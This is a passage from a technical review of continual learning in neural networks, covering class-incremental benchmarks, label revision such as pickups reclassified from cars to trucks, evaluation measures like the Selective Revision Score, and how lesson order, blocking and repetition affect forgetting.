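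The Split MNIST scores suggest that the weak factor in the formula is usually the stage. With EWC, van de Ven and colleagues measured 99.1% accuracy when the network was given the stage and 20.6% when it had to choose among all ten digits. The gap slightly overstates the effect of being given the stage, because the task-incremental networks also had a separate output layer for each stage, which protects old weights from new training.

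The features a network learns provide better evidence. *Continual learning* methods can preserve everything a network learned within each stage without giving it the features it needs to distinguish classes from different stages. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network learns to tell red squares from blue squares, and later red circles from blue circles. Colour is enough in both stages, so the network need not learn shape. If it has learned only colour, it cannot tell a red square from a red circle when it has to name all four.

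They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by training two versions of a network with replay. One learned its features by comparing all the categories seen so far, and the other by comparing only categories within the same stage. They then retrained both output layers on a balanced set of stored images from every stage, to remove the bias towards recent categories. With ten stages and 20 stored images per category, the first version reached 41% accuracy and the second 35%. With the largest memory, the scores were 67% and 57%, a gap that is hard to attribute to forgetting. The gap disappeared when the memory held only five images per category, presumably because so few images give little information about how the stages differ.

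*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2021) describes a similar pattern in LwF. LwF's features were about as good as those from joint training within individual stages, but much worse across all categories.

Khademi Nori and Kim prove that a classifier trained only on within-stage comparisons cannot be optimal, even if it forgets nothing. However, the proof assumes most of its conclusion, namely that the within-stage loss and the full loss have different minima. They also hypothesize that the accuracy of such methods is at most 100/T per cent with T stages, or 10% with ten stages. This limit does not hold in general, since LwF reaches 25.6% on CIFAR-100, well above it.

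Van de Ven and colleagues suggest learning a separate model of what each category looks like, then choosing the category whose model fits the image best. This requires no comparisons between categories during training. In their tests on CIFAR-100, such a classifier scored 46.8%, only three percentage points below joint training.

### Simple baselines and pretrained models

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) showed how well a method could do on these benchmarks without really learning continually. GDumb stores images as they arrive. When its memory is full, it makes room for new categories by discarding images from the largest ones. At test time, it trains a new network from scratch on only the stored images.

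On CIFAR-10, with memory for 1,000 images, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy. The best competitor that trained on the stream only once reached 47.6%, and five passes raised that to 49.3%. GDumb trained in 60 seconds on a modest graphics card, while the well-known method GEM took almost an hour and a half on a better one.

GDumb discards everything outside its memory, so a method that loses to it has gained little from the rest of the data, or wasted what it gained. Some of GDumb's advantage may come from better training, since it could make many passes over its stored images and used strong data augmentation (altered copies of the images). It also did not win everywhere, and its ranking against iCaRL reversed when the benchmark divided CIFAR-100's 100 categories differently. With the categories split into 20 stages, GDumb's accuracy averaged over the stages was 45.2%, against 58.8% for iCaRL.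 When the network learned 50 categories at the start and then one at a time, GDumb scored 58.4% and iCaRL 44.2%.

*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that random features computed from raw pixels consistently did better than features from deep networks designed to learn from a stream in a single pass.

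Scores for small networks without pretraining are still low. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, tested several methods on CIFAR-10 in five stages. Ordinary training scored 17.5%, EWC 18.7% and the replay method DER++ 28.4%. Their own method, which holds the old outputs steady in the directions most at risk, scored 32.0%.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the benchmark and method have the same names. For LwF on Split MNIST, Hidekel and Raviv report 80.3% accuracy, while van de Ven and colleagues found 21.9%. The two versions of LwF may well have used different images to preserve the network's old outputs.

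Pretraining has changed the scores far more than any of these methods. One simple approach freezes a large image model already trained on other data, averages its features for each category, and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. By 2022 this had reached 88.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten stages, more than most continual-learning methods that started from the same model. Precog's *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary from the research group behind the random-features work, reports that training only a simple classifier on top of pretrained features beat most methods that kept adjusting the pretrained model.

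Pretraining alone does not guarantee a high score. Hidekel and Raviv also froze a pretrained network, the older and smaller ResNet-18, and trained an output layer on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Their best methods reached about 40%. The features were fixed, but the output layer learned one stage at a time, so it could still confuse classes from different stages. The gap between 40% and 88.5% also reflects the quality of the features, and we cannot tell from these two results how much each cause contributes.

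A high score with a frozen model is also weak evidence of continual learning. The averages do not depend on the order in which the categories arrive, and the pretraining data probably included many of the same kinds of object. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how good such a model's features were before the first stage.

### The built-in assumptions

Class-incremental benchmarks share several assumptions, and the road camera's history breaks nearly all of them.

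| Assumption | In the benchmark | In the road camera's history |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint classes | Each category belongs to one stage | "Car" and "truck" cover the same objects as "vehicle" |
| Permanent labels | An image keeps its first label | A pickup goes from "vehicle" to "car" to "truck" and back |
| Clean boundaries | The learner knows when a stage begins | Corrected labels could arrive gradually or unannounced |
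| No returns | A finished stage never comes back | The old "vehicle" category comes back |
| Joint training as the ideal | Pooling all the data gives the target score | Pooled data contain contradictory labels for pickups |

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. In the setting Zhou and colleagues call "blurry", for example, old categories can reappear in later stages. But their labels stay the same, so the learner gets more practice and has nothing to correct.

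The theory of Kim and colleagues also depends on the assumption that every image belongs to exactly one stage. Without it, P(stage given x) doesn't make sense. A pickup was labeled "vehicle" in one stage and "truck" in another, so it doesn't come from a single stage.

The forgetting score fails more obviously. If a network learns the split perfectly but the testers keep the old labels, its accuracy on "vehicle" falls from 100% to 0%, giving it the worst possible forgetting score. Prabhu and colleagues had already pointed out that such measures fail under milder changes, such as blurred boundaries between stages. They also criticized fixing the set of categories in advance and never testing on objects outside it.

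Mitchell and colleagues argue that many methods have come to depend on these conventions. One of their examples is a system that recognizes facial expressions from 12 muscle regions, each active or inactive. If each combination of active regions counts as a category, there are 4,096 categories, and 32 regions would give more than four billion. iCaRL chooses which images to store by finding those closest to the average of their category, but most of these categories would have no images to average.

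Their other examples are less like classification. In one, a robot arm has to keep its hand on the surface of a sphere to avoid collisions. EWC keeps the weights near their old values, but a small change in the weights can still take the hand off the surface. In another, players of the strategy game StarCraft II wall off their bases to guard against an early attack that opponents rarely attempt. Stored games would contain few such attacks, so they would be a poor way to remember why the wall matters.

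The example closest to concept revision is a robot that pushes boxes whose contents it cannot see. The right push depends on where the weight lies, which varies continuously, so there are no separate stages to protect. If the robot preserves too much of what it learned from a few early boxes, it cannot improve when it meets more boxes like them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that some forgetting is desirable here. They argue from imagined cases, not experiments, so they identify where current methods would probably perform poorly but do not measure how poorly. None of their cases involves redefining a category and requiring the system to drop the old definition.

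Critics of the standard set-up grant that it is reproducible, transparent and simple. Anyone can divide CIFAR-100 into ten stages and check a published score. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that it poorly reflects how data change in the real world, but defend it as a convenient way to study difficulties in isolation. This artificial setting let them show that EWC almost matches joint training when the network is told the stage and fails when it is not. That difference would have been much harder to see with messier data.

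Permanent labels also make forgetting simple to measure, because testers can subtract a network's later accuracy on old classes from its earlier accuracy. If some of the old answers should change, testers first have to mark which ones.

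## When the correct answer itself changes

### Seven kinds of revision

Which old answers should change depends on the kind of revision.

| Revision | Example | What happens to the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Some pictures of a "bear" gain the label "polar bear" | Still right, but incomplete |
| Split | "Sidewalk" becomes "sidewalk" and "driveway" | Wrong for driveways |
| Merge | "Child" and "police officer" become "special subject" | Wrong for both |
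| Boundary change | Payments count as suspicious above 3,000 instead of 5,000 | Wrong between the two amounts |
| Exception | Birds fly, but penguins do not | Wrong for penguins |
| Withdrawal | A shop drops its "DVD" category | Wrong, and no new label replaces it |
| Return | "Car" and "truck" become "vehicle" again | An older answer is right again |

The bear example comes from *IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2020). Polar bears are still bears, so refining a category never makes the old answer wrong, but splitting one can. Lin and colleagues describe how Mapillary's curators divided "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway", so that "sidewalk" no longer covers driveways. Anyone comparing the two lists of categories would notice the new name but could easily miss that "sidewalk" had changed its meaning.

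The kinds overlap. An exception, for instance, is a small boundary change that leaves a general rule in place for everything else.

### Which part of the data changes

The probability of meeting an input X with the correct answer Y splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often, and P(Y given X) is the rule that assigns answers to them. Fog changes P(X) because the road camera records different pictures, but the correct label for a car is still "car". Reclassifying pickups as trucks changes P(Y given X), even if the pictures stay the same.

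| Setting | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions, such as fog | Changes | Stays the same |
| New category | Changes | Stays the same for inputs already learned |
| Pure revision | Stays the same | Changes for some inputs already learned |
| Revision under new conditions | Changes | Changes for some inputs already learned |

The usual terms do not separate additions from revisions very well. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(X) alone "covariate shift" and any change in P(Y given X) "semantic shift". But one of its examples of semantic shift is a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. This is an addition rather than a revision, because the classifier never learned an answer for foxes.

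Lamaakal and colleagues define the affected region as the set of inputs x for which the old and new rules differ by more than a tolerance δ:

½ × sum over all labels of |P_old(label given x) − P_new(label given x)| > δ

A label that exists under only one of the rules has probability 0 under the other. Suppose 90% of annotators used to call a certain pickup a car and 10% called it a truck, and now 20% call it a car and 80% a truck. Each label's probability has changed by 0.7, so half the sum of the changes is also 0.7, and the pickup is in the affected region if δ is less than 0.7. When each rule gives every input a single label, δ can be 0, and the region is all the inputs whose label changes.

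A small edit to a rule can change the correct answer for many cases. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of the payment threshold. Lowering it from 5,000 to 3,000 affects only the payments between those amounts, but if most payments fall in that range, most of the answers change.

The definition also compares labels, not meanings. If the camera's owners renamed "vehicle" to "motor vehicle", every vehicle would be in the affected region, even though the owners would only need to rename one of the network's outputs. Lin and colleagues call renaming trivial to address.

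### One input, two answers

In the two-weight network, some weights fit both lessons when the second lesson adds an example, but none do when that lesson changes the answer for (1, 0) from 1 to 0. Extra capacity does not help with a revision, because a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. For (1, 0), the output with the lowest total squared error over both lessons is 0.5, which is wrong for both.

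Telling the network the date can resolve the contradiction. Add an input d that is 0 before the revision and 1 after it:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃d

With the weights (1, 0, −1), the output for (1, 0) is 1 before the revision and 0 after it. But every other output also drops by 1 after the revision, so the output for (0, 1) becomes −1 when it should stay at 0.

The date therefore has to interact with the input it concerns. If the last term is w₃dx₁ instead, the same weights still change the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0, and the output for (0, 1) stays at 0. A network with hidden units can learn such interactions, but its training data must include unaffected inputs with the new date. Without them, a network that changes all its answers after the revision has the same loss as one that changes only the affected ones.

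### Why joint training stops being the ideal

Suppose the owners pool 1,000 old pictures of pickups with the label "car" and 100 new ones with the label "truck", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. If the network gives "car" a probability of p and "truck" the rest, the usual loss on these pictures is

loss = −1,000 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when 1,000/p = 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. The network then answers "car" for every pickup, so its accuracy on pickups under the current definition is zero. A larger network or longer training would not help, because this is already the best fit to the data. To change the answer to "truck", the owners would need more than 1,000 new pictures, or to weight each of the 100 more than ten times as heavily as an old one.

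Training on the 100 new pictures alone would teach the network to classify pickups correctly, though it would probably make some of its other answers worse. Ordinary sequential training therefore beats joint training on the inputs whose correct answer has changed, the reverse of their usual order on benchmarks. Joint training becomes a sensible target again once someone updates the old labels.

### IIRC: old labels that stay true

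Abdelsalam and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem with their benchmark, Incremental Implicitly-Refined Classification (IIRC). They arranged existing image collections into broad and narrow classes and always taught the broad class first. The version based on CIFAR-100 has 22 stages and 115 classes, 15 of them broad. During training, each picture has only the current stage's label, so a pickup might be labeled "vehicle" in one stage and "pickup truck" in a later one. About 20% of the images of such narrow classes appear twice, once under each label.

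At test time the network has to give every label that applies. Its score for an image is

(correct labels given ÷ labels that are correct, given or both) × (correct labels given ÷ all labels given)

For a pickup, the correct labels are "vehicle" and "pickup truck". A network that outputs only "pickup truck" scores 1/2 × 1/1 = 0.5. One that outputs both labels plus "bus" scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, so adding wrong labels lowers the score.

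Abdelsalam and colleagues compared two networks that could keep every old image. One trained on the images with the labels they had when they arrived, and the other trained on them with all the labels that currently applied. After the first stage, the networks scored 0.72 and 0.71 respectively. After the last, the network with the original labels scored 0.35 and the one with updated labels scored 0.63, so unlimited memory was clearly not enough to maintain performance. But the gap does not measure the harm from outdated labels alone, because the first network's new images also lacked some labels that applied. For example, a new image labeled "pickup truck" was not also labeled "vehicle".

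With only 20 stored images per class, replay ended at 0.13. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Implicitly-Refined Classification* (2022) explains that a polar bear image stored in memory with the label "bear" keeps that label in all later stages.

The networks also applied new labels too widely. After about half the stages, a version of iCaRL correctly labelled pickup trucks as vehicles 94% of the time. But it labelled vehicles as pickup trucks 44% of the time, although only 12.5% of the vehicles were pickups.

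IIRC never requires a network to give up an answer, because "vehicle" is still correct after the network learns the label "pickup truck". Abdelsalam and colleagues distinguish IIRC from concept drift for this reason.

### LECO: old labels that become too coarse

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, LECO (Learning with Evolving Class Ontology), tests the network only on the newest categories. In the version based on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the labels change from 123 biological orders to 810 species. The learner keeps all the old images and their old labels, which *CLEO* criticizes because forgetting does not arise when a network can retrain on everything.

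Mixing old and new labels worked very well here, although the pickup calculation might lead one to expect it to fail. A network that had learned the orders and then trained only on 50,000 new images with species labels reached 73.6% accuracy. Adding the old images with their old labels raised this to 83.0%, close to the 84.5% of a network whose old images also had species labels.

The method avoided the contradiction by giving each labelling scheme its own output layer on top of shared features. "Order" and "species" labels never competed for the same outputs, and the choice of layer indicated which scheme applied, as a date would.

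Another method used a single output layer and calculated the probability of each old label by adding up the probabilities of the new labels it covers. If a network gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for "car", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", its probability for "vehicle" is 0.8. Training on an old "vehicle" label then raises the combined probability of "car" and "truck" without favouring either. Lin and colleagues combined this method with species labels that a network had guessed for the old images, and used the old labels to correct guesses from the wrong taxonomic order. This brought accuracy to 84.3%.

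The sum only works if the old label is still true at a coarser level. It would not help if a pickup's label changed from "car" to "truck", because "car" would then be false, not just vague. The Mapillary results may reflect this limit. That revision merged some categories, so not all the new ones fit inside old ones, and summing did no better than separate output layers (31.04 against 31.05 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true image regions).

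LECO also shows that learning outdated labels can help a network learn the new ones. Lin and colleagues relabelled the old iNaturalist images with species and trained two networks on them. The one trained from scratch reached 65.8% accuracy, while the one that had already learned the orders reached 71.3%. Both used the same images, so extra images do not explain the difference. The old features still needed to change, because accuracy was 54.6% when the researchers froze them and trained only a new output layer.

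### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Most inputs that a network receives in use have no labels. Lamaakal and colleagues prove that such inputs cannot reveal a pure revision, however many of them there are. Imagine two possible worlds. In one, pickups still count as cars, and in the other they count as trucks. The same pictures arrive equally often in both, so any set of n pictures, drawn independently, has the same probability in either world:

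P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

Any detector that outputs "old rule" or "new rule" based only on the pictures must output "new rule" equally often in both worlds, because the pictures have the same distribution in both. If it outputs "new rule" 30% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time in the old world and 70% of the time in the new one. When both worlds are equally likely, its error rate is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Replacing the 30% with any other percentage gives the same error rate. If the old world has a probability of 90%, the best strategy is to ignore the pictures and always answer "old rule", which is wrong 10% of the time.

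The proof requires P(X) to be exactly the same in both worlds. If a company revised its categories while expanding into a new city, a detector could pick up the unfamiliar streets, but it could not tell from them which category had changed, or whether any had.

For pure revisions, this rules out methods that adapt a network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The proof shows that the network also needs some information about the answers, but not what form it must take. Lamaakal and colleagues provide a written definition and a few newly labelled examples, though enough new labels could be enough without a definition. A definition alone can fail if it is too vague ("classify suspicious vehicles differently") or depends on something a camera cannot see, such as whether a van has a commercial registration.

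### Announced revisions and hidden drift

Research on concept drift mostly deals with unannounced changes. In *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2021) contrast data-stream mining, which assumes that only the most recent data are relevant, with continual learning, which assumes that whatever a network has learned stays valid. Each assumption is wrong for part of the data in a full curriculum.

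One study simulated a user's changing tastes by labelling image categories "like" or "dislike" and later reversing some of the labels without notice. Such reversals are a problem for a memory that groups stored images by label and similarity. When the user stops liking a subject, new pictures of it join the "dislike" groups, but the old "like" group stays as it was, so replay keeps teaching the outdated preference.

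A system can detect a hidden revision only through labels or errors, and it can easily miss a small one. If a revision affects 5% of inputs and the system receives correct labels for a random sample of 20, the chance that the sample includes no affected input is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 labels to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, a single surprising label could be an annotator's mistake.

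An announcement can remove this delay. Once a new payment threshold is announced, the system can apply the old and new rules to every stored record and list the ones whose labels differ, before it makes any errors. Lamaakal tests such revisions with the RuleShift-Bench benchmark. Visual concepts rarely come with a rule that a computer can run. "Pickups are now trucks" is a clear announcement, but if the pickups were labeled only "car", someone still has to find them among the cars.

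### Scoring a revision

Lamaakal and colleagues divide the test images into affected and unaffected ones and measure:

- rewrite accuracy (RA), the share of affected images that the network gets right under the new definition
- preservation accuracy (PA), the share of unaffected images that it gets right
- obsolete retention (OR), how often it still gives the outdated answer on affected images

They combine the first two in a Selective Revision Score (SRS):

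SRS = 2 × RA × PA / (RA + PA)

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, of which 100 show pickups, whose correct label has changed from "car" to "truck". After a cautious update, the network calls 70 of the pickups trucks, 25 cars and 5 bicycles. It gets 855 of the other 900 images right. Its rewrite accuracy is 70%, its obsolete retention 25% and its preservation accuracy 95%. The combined score is 2 × 0.70 × 0.95 / 1.65, or 0.81. The table compares this network with two other invented ones.

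| | RA | PA | OR | Overall accuracy | SRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0% | 97% | 100% | 87.3% | 0 |
| Cautious update | 70% | 95% | 25% | 92.5% | 0.81 |
| Aggressive update | 95% | 80% | 3% | 81.5% | 0.87 |

Overall accuracy weights the two regions by size, so here it equals 0.1 × RA + 0.9 × PA. The network without an update gets every pickup wrong, yet its overall accuracy is almost six points higher than that of the aggressive update. Its combined score (SRS) is zero, because the score is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either accuracy is low. An SRS of 0.90 guarantees that both accuracies are at least about 82%.

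But the combined score doesn't account for how many images each region contains. The aggressive update ranks first, even though its network gets only 25 more pickups right than the cautious one and gets 135 more of the other images wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so the separate figures are more informative.

Obsolete retention distinguishes pickups that the network still classifies as cars from those it now misclassifies as something else. Lamaakal and colleagues describe it both as the share of predictions that are outdated and as the probability the network still assigns to outdated labels. These can differ a lot. If a network assigns a pickup a probability of 0.55 for the new label "truck" and 0.45 for the old label "car", obsolete retention for that pickup is 0 by the first definition and 0.45 by the second.

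### EvoShift-Bench

Lamaakal and colleagues designed these measures for EvoShift-Bench, which creates revisions from existing image collections. Each image has a detailed annotation that never changes, such as its species. An old rule and a new rule each turn this annotation into a label, so the testers know exactly which images a revision affects.

| Shift type | Example | Image collections |
|---|---|---|
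| Split | "Vehicle" becomes "car" and "truck" | ImageNet, iNaturalist, DomainNet |
| Merge | "Husky" and "malamute" become "northern dog" | ImageNet, iNaturalist, DomainNet |
| Boundary revision | A different set of features decides a bird's class | CUB-200 |
| Insertion | A broad category gains a new subclass | ImageNet, iNaturalist, DomainNet |
| Partial redefinition | Only some of the concepts change | ImageNet |
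| Recurring shift | Labels go from family to genus and back | ImageNet, iNaturalist, CUB-200 |
| Mixed shift | Labels change while photographs give way to sketches | ImageNet, DomainNet |

CUB-200 contains images of 200 kinds of bird, annotated with 312 visual attributes. In one revision, the old rule puts birds with a red wing in class A and all others in class B. The new rule also puts birds with a striped breast in class A. Only birds with a striped breast and no red wing change class, and the list of classes stays the same. Class-incremental benchmarks have no equivalent test. Even revisions that insert a new category differ from ordinary class-incremental learning, because the new category is split off from an existing one.

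In EvoShift-Bench, the learner starts with a network that follows the old rule. It receives the old and new definitions in writing, a pool of unlabelled images, and between 1 and 16 newly labelled examples for each changed concept (four by default). It is not told which images in the pool are affected. The benchmark therefore tests announced revisions, and a good score is little evidence that a method could detect an unannounced one.

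For recurring shifts, Lamaakal and colleagues also measure a recovery gap, the difference between a network's accuracy when a definition first applies and its accuracy after the definition returns. The network gets newly labelled examples at each change, so a small gap, like fast relearning, does not prove that it retained any of the old definition.

None of the seven types is a withdrawal. The revisions are also more regular than Mapillary's, whose curators relabelled their images from scratch, so the new labels do not follow from the old ones by a fixed rule. Lamaakal and colleagues designed both the benchmark and SemReWrite, the method that scores highest in their tests on it.

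## How the order and repetition of lessons affect forgetting

How much a network retains from the same lessons can vary greatly with how a teacher arranges them. The teacher can reorder the lessons, teach each one in a long block or mix them together, and return to old ones after shorter or longer gaps, all without changing the learning algorithm. Shuffling every example is the extreme form of mixing, but it requires all the data from the start.

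### The order of categories

In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2023) took five categories from each of three collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs) and taught them one at a time in all 120 possible orders, showing each image once. The features came from a frozen network trained on other categories, so only the output layer learned. With no protection against forgetting, final accuracy ranged from 19% to 26%, depending on the order. Guessing among five categories gives 20%, so even the best order left the network little better than chance.

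They also gave each order a score that combines the final average accuracy α with β, the drop in accuracy on the first category:

F = 2 / (β + 1/α)

The best and worst orders differed by 0.07 to 0.09. For comparison, a network that learns the first category perfectly and nothing afterwards scores 2 / (0 + 5) = 0.40, and one that always answers with the latest category scores 2 / (1 + 5) = 0.33. Replay with a memory of about 2% of the training images averaged 0.99 on the digits, 0.87 on the clothing and 0.69 on the photographs. The score cannot exceed 0.52 when accuracy is 26%, so replay helped far more than the best order did.

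In a parallel experiment, 242 people learned to recognize five families of invented objects. They started with two families and then learned one more at a time, with 30 seconds of training per family. The best orders for people were more similar to the best orders for networks than random orders were. But there were 60 possible orders and only about four people per order, so the human ranking is probably noisy.

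In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) used a mathematical model to derive two rules for ordering tasks: the least typical task should come first and the most typical last, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. For five tasks in a chain, A to E, where each task is most similar to those next to it, the order A, B, C, D, E was among the worst and A, E, C, D, B among the best. The worst order had about seven times the error of the best. Orders based on either rule also outperformed random orders in small networks that learned a series of two-way image classifications.

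Singh and colleagues agree that the second category should be very different from the first, but their procedure for designing orders starts with a category near the centre of the others rather than an unusual one. This difference may arise because they taught single categories, while Li and Hiratani taught complete two-way tasks. Neither rule for choosing the first lesson seems safe to apply everywhere.

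### Why dissimilar neighbours help, and when they fail

In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) use geometry to explain why it helps to put dissimilar lessons next to each other. In the two-weight network from earlier, the weights that fit the old example (input (1, 0), target 1) form the line w₁ = 1. The weights that fit the new example (input (1, 1), target 0) form the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. The lines cross at (1, −1), the only weights that fit both examples.

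Training fully on one example moves the weights to the nearest point on its line. The step from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) halved the old output, but it also reduced the weights' distance from the point where the two lines cross from 1 to about 0.71. Each such move multiplies this distance by the cosine of the angle between the lines, so the distance shrinks faster when the angle is larger.

Suppose the lines for four lessons cross at one point, at angles of 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°. If the teacher teaches them in that order, each move after the first multiplies the distance to the crossing point by cos 20°, and 83% of it remains at the end. With the order 0°, 60°, 20°, 40°, the factors are 0.50, 0.77 and 0.94, and only 36% remains.

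Tsipory and colleagues tested a greedy rule that always picks the remaining lesson farthest from the current weights. It beat random orders on average, both on artificial regression tasks and on 50 two-way classification tasks from CIFAR-100. However, they constructed collections of lessons on which the rule fails. If it uses each lesson only once, the average loss stays at roughly an eighth of its maximum or more, however many lessons there are. Under random orders, the expected loss approaches zero as the number of lessons grows. Letting the greedy rule repeat lessons prevents this failure, as does switching to a random order once the changes to the weights become small.

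The best order also depends on when the network has to perform well. Tsipory and colleagues note that placing similar lessons next to each other can be better if the network needs to perform well on each lesson as it arrives, because each lesson prepares the network for the next.

All of this assumes that some set of weights fits every lesson. When a revision changes the correct answer for (1, 0) from 1 to 0, the two lines are w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 0. They are parallel, so no set of weights fits both lessons, whatever their order. The weights end up on the line of whichever lesson came last, so a teacher who wants the new answer has to teach it last.

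A teacher often has little choice about the order of lessons. Li and Hiratani acknowledge that their method needs data from all the tasks in advance. The road camera's owners, for example, could not have taught the correction about pickups before they knew about it.

Order still matters when interpreting benchmark results. Researchers typically test only a few of the about 10⁹² ways to divide 100 categories into ten ordered stages of ten. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) argues that such small samples give biased averages and severely understate how much performance varies. It proposes searching for unusually easy and hard sequences.

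The paper also reports that class-incremental methods do better when the stages resemble each other, which seems to contradict the advice to make neighbouring stages dissimilar. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found similar results because they changed which categories shared a stage, and stages that each mix very different categories end up resembling one another. This would fit Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that networks forget less after learning deer and ships together. If so, the benefit comes from variety within a stage, which reordering fixed stages cannot provide.

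### Blocked and interleaved practice

Blocked practice covers one task for a long stretch before moving to the next, while interleaved practice switches between tasks. *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) found that people and networks can need opposite schedules.

About 200 adults played a game with two gardens, north and south, in which they decided whether to plant each tree. In one garden, success depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how branchy it was. The players had to work out these rules from the results. All had 200 training trials per garden, either in one block of 200, in blocks of 20, in blocks of 2 or in random order. The final test used new trees, switched randomly between gardens and gave no feedback.

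Players who had trained in blocks of 200 did best, beating the interleaved group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group with blocks of 2 by 0.80. They were better even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although they had experienced only one change in training. The errors suggest that this was because players tended to use a separate rule for each garden after blocked practice, while interleaved practice more often led to a single compromise based on both leafiness and branchiness.

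However, when Flesch and colleagues changed the rules to depend on combinations of leafiness and branchiness that are hard to put into words, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The blocked group still separated the two rules better, but it made more random errors. In another experiment with the original rules, blocked practice helped most when players tended to sort trees by leafiness and branchiness before training.

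Image networks trained on the same task showed the reverse pattern, reaching near-perfect accuracy with interleaved practice. When practice was blocked, their accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance after each switch. Flesch and colleagues then gave the network features from a second network, which had learned to compress and reconstruct tree images without labels. This reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

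*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes a similar contrast with stories. People read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. The café in the opening sentence indicated which of two patterns each story followed. In simulations, blocked training caused interference in models that did not separate the patterns, but these models performed almost perfectly with interleaved training.

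In both experiments, a cue showed which rule applied, so neither rule replaced the other. The advantage of blocked practice for people may not carry over to revising a rule. If the north garden got a new rule, for example, players would have to stop using the old one.

### When old categories return

*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) uses training sequences in which old categories come back, which standard class-incremental benchmarks don't allow. In one experiment with 500 stages, each category had a 20% chance of reappearing in any stage after its first. These repetitions come from the environment, whereas in replay the learner selects which stored examples to repeat.

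Early in the sequence, plain training's accuracy on a category fell to zero as soon as that category was absent. Later the drops became smaller, even though the algorithm had not changed. Plain training was about 25 percentage points less accurate than replay at stage 100 and 7 points less accurate by stage 500. Hemati and colleagues also found that the early layers' weights stabilized while later layers kept changing, and that moving between weights from nearby stages reduced accuracy less and less.

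Given enough time, random return visits can therefore provide much of the benefit of replay, but they do not help categories that rarely return. In another experiment on CIFAR-100, 70% of the categories appeared in every stage after their first, and 30% had only a 10% chance of returning. Plain training reached a final accuracy of 49% overall but only 7% on categories absent from the current stage. The overall figure largely hides this weakness because most categories were common. A form of replay that reserved more memory for rare categories reached 58% overall and 45% on the absent ones.

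Repetition also affects which methods perform well. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a competition in which contestants trained networks on 50-stage sequences and could not store images. The most successful entries combined several copies of a network, each trained on a different but overlapping set of categories. One finalist scored each category using the most recent copies trained on it.

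The labels stay the same in all of these sequences. After a concept is revised, returning to earlier lessons helps only if their labels have been updated. Combining copies of a network has a further weakness, because a copy that learned "vehicle" before the split still favours that label.

### Recovery before an old document returns

If lessons return in a fixed cycle, a network can start recovering an old lesson before seeing it again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles in the same order five times. They made ten updates on each article before moving to the next. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as usual until around the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had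 forgotten. This recovery did not happen when they shuffled the other articles on every pass.

They measure the effect as

recovery = (peak loss − loss just before the return) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous visit)

If the loss is 1.0 after one visit, peaks at 3.0, and then falls to 1.8 before the next visit, recovery is 1.2 / 2.0, or 60%.

Training on an article helped the model with the previous article almost as much as with the next one, so the model does not appear to predict which article comes next. Yang and colleagues think neighbouring articles come to have similar internal representations during the repeated cycle, so an update on one also helps the model with the others nearby. The final layer's weights traced a spiral, with one loop per pass through the articles. As the weights came back towards their earlier position, the loss on the first article fell before the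 model trained on it again.

Recovery was much stronger in models with 410 million weights than in those with 160 million, and stronger still in larger models. It also appeared in some image networks and, less strongly, in models that started from random weights. Varying the articles slightly between passes weakened recovery but did not eliminate it.

A fixed cycle also improved predictions of the next article. Excluding the first pass, the billion-weight model's average loss just before training on each article was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. This does not show that the model knows all the articles better at the end with a fixed order. Because the experiment tested the model on articles it had trained on, it measures memory for particular texts.

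Yang and colleagues kept every answer the same between visits. If two definitions alternated on a regular schedule, the same mechanism might help a network return to the old definition, but it might also revive that definition before it was correct again.

### Teaching an exception: birds and penguins

In *Continual Reasoning*, Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez (2023) used the order of lessons to make a system revise a conclusion. They taught it that birds fly, then that penguins are birds that do not fly. In classical logic these statements contradict each other, because a penguin would have to both fly and not fly.

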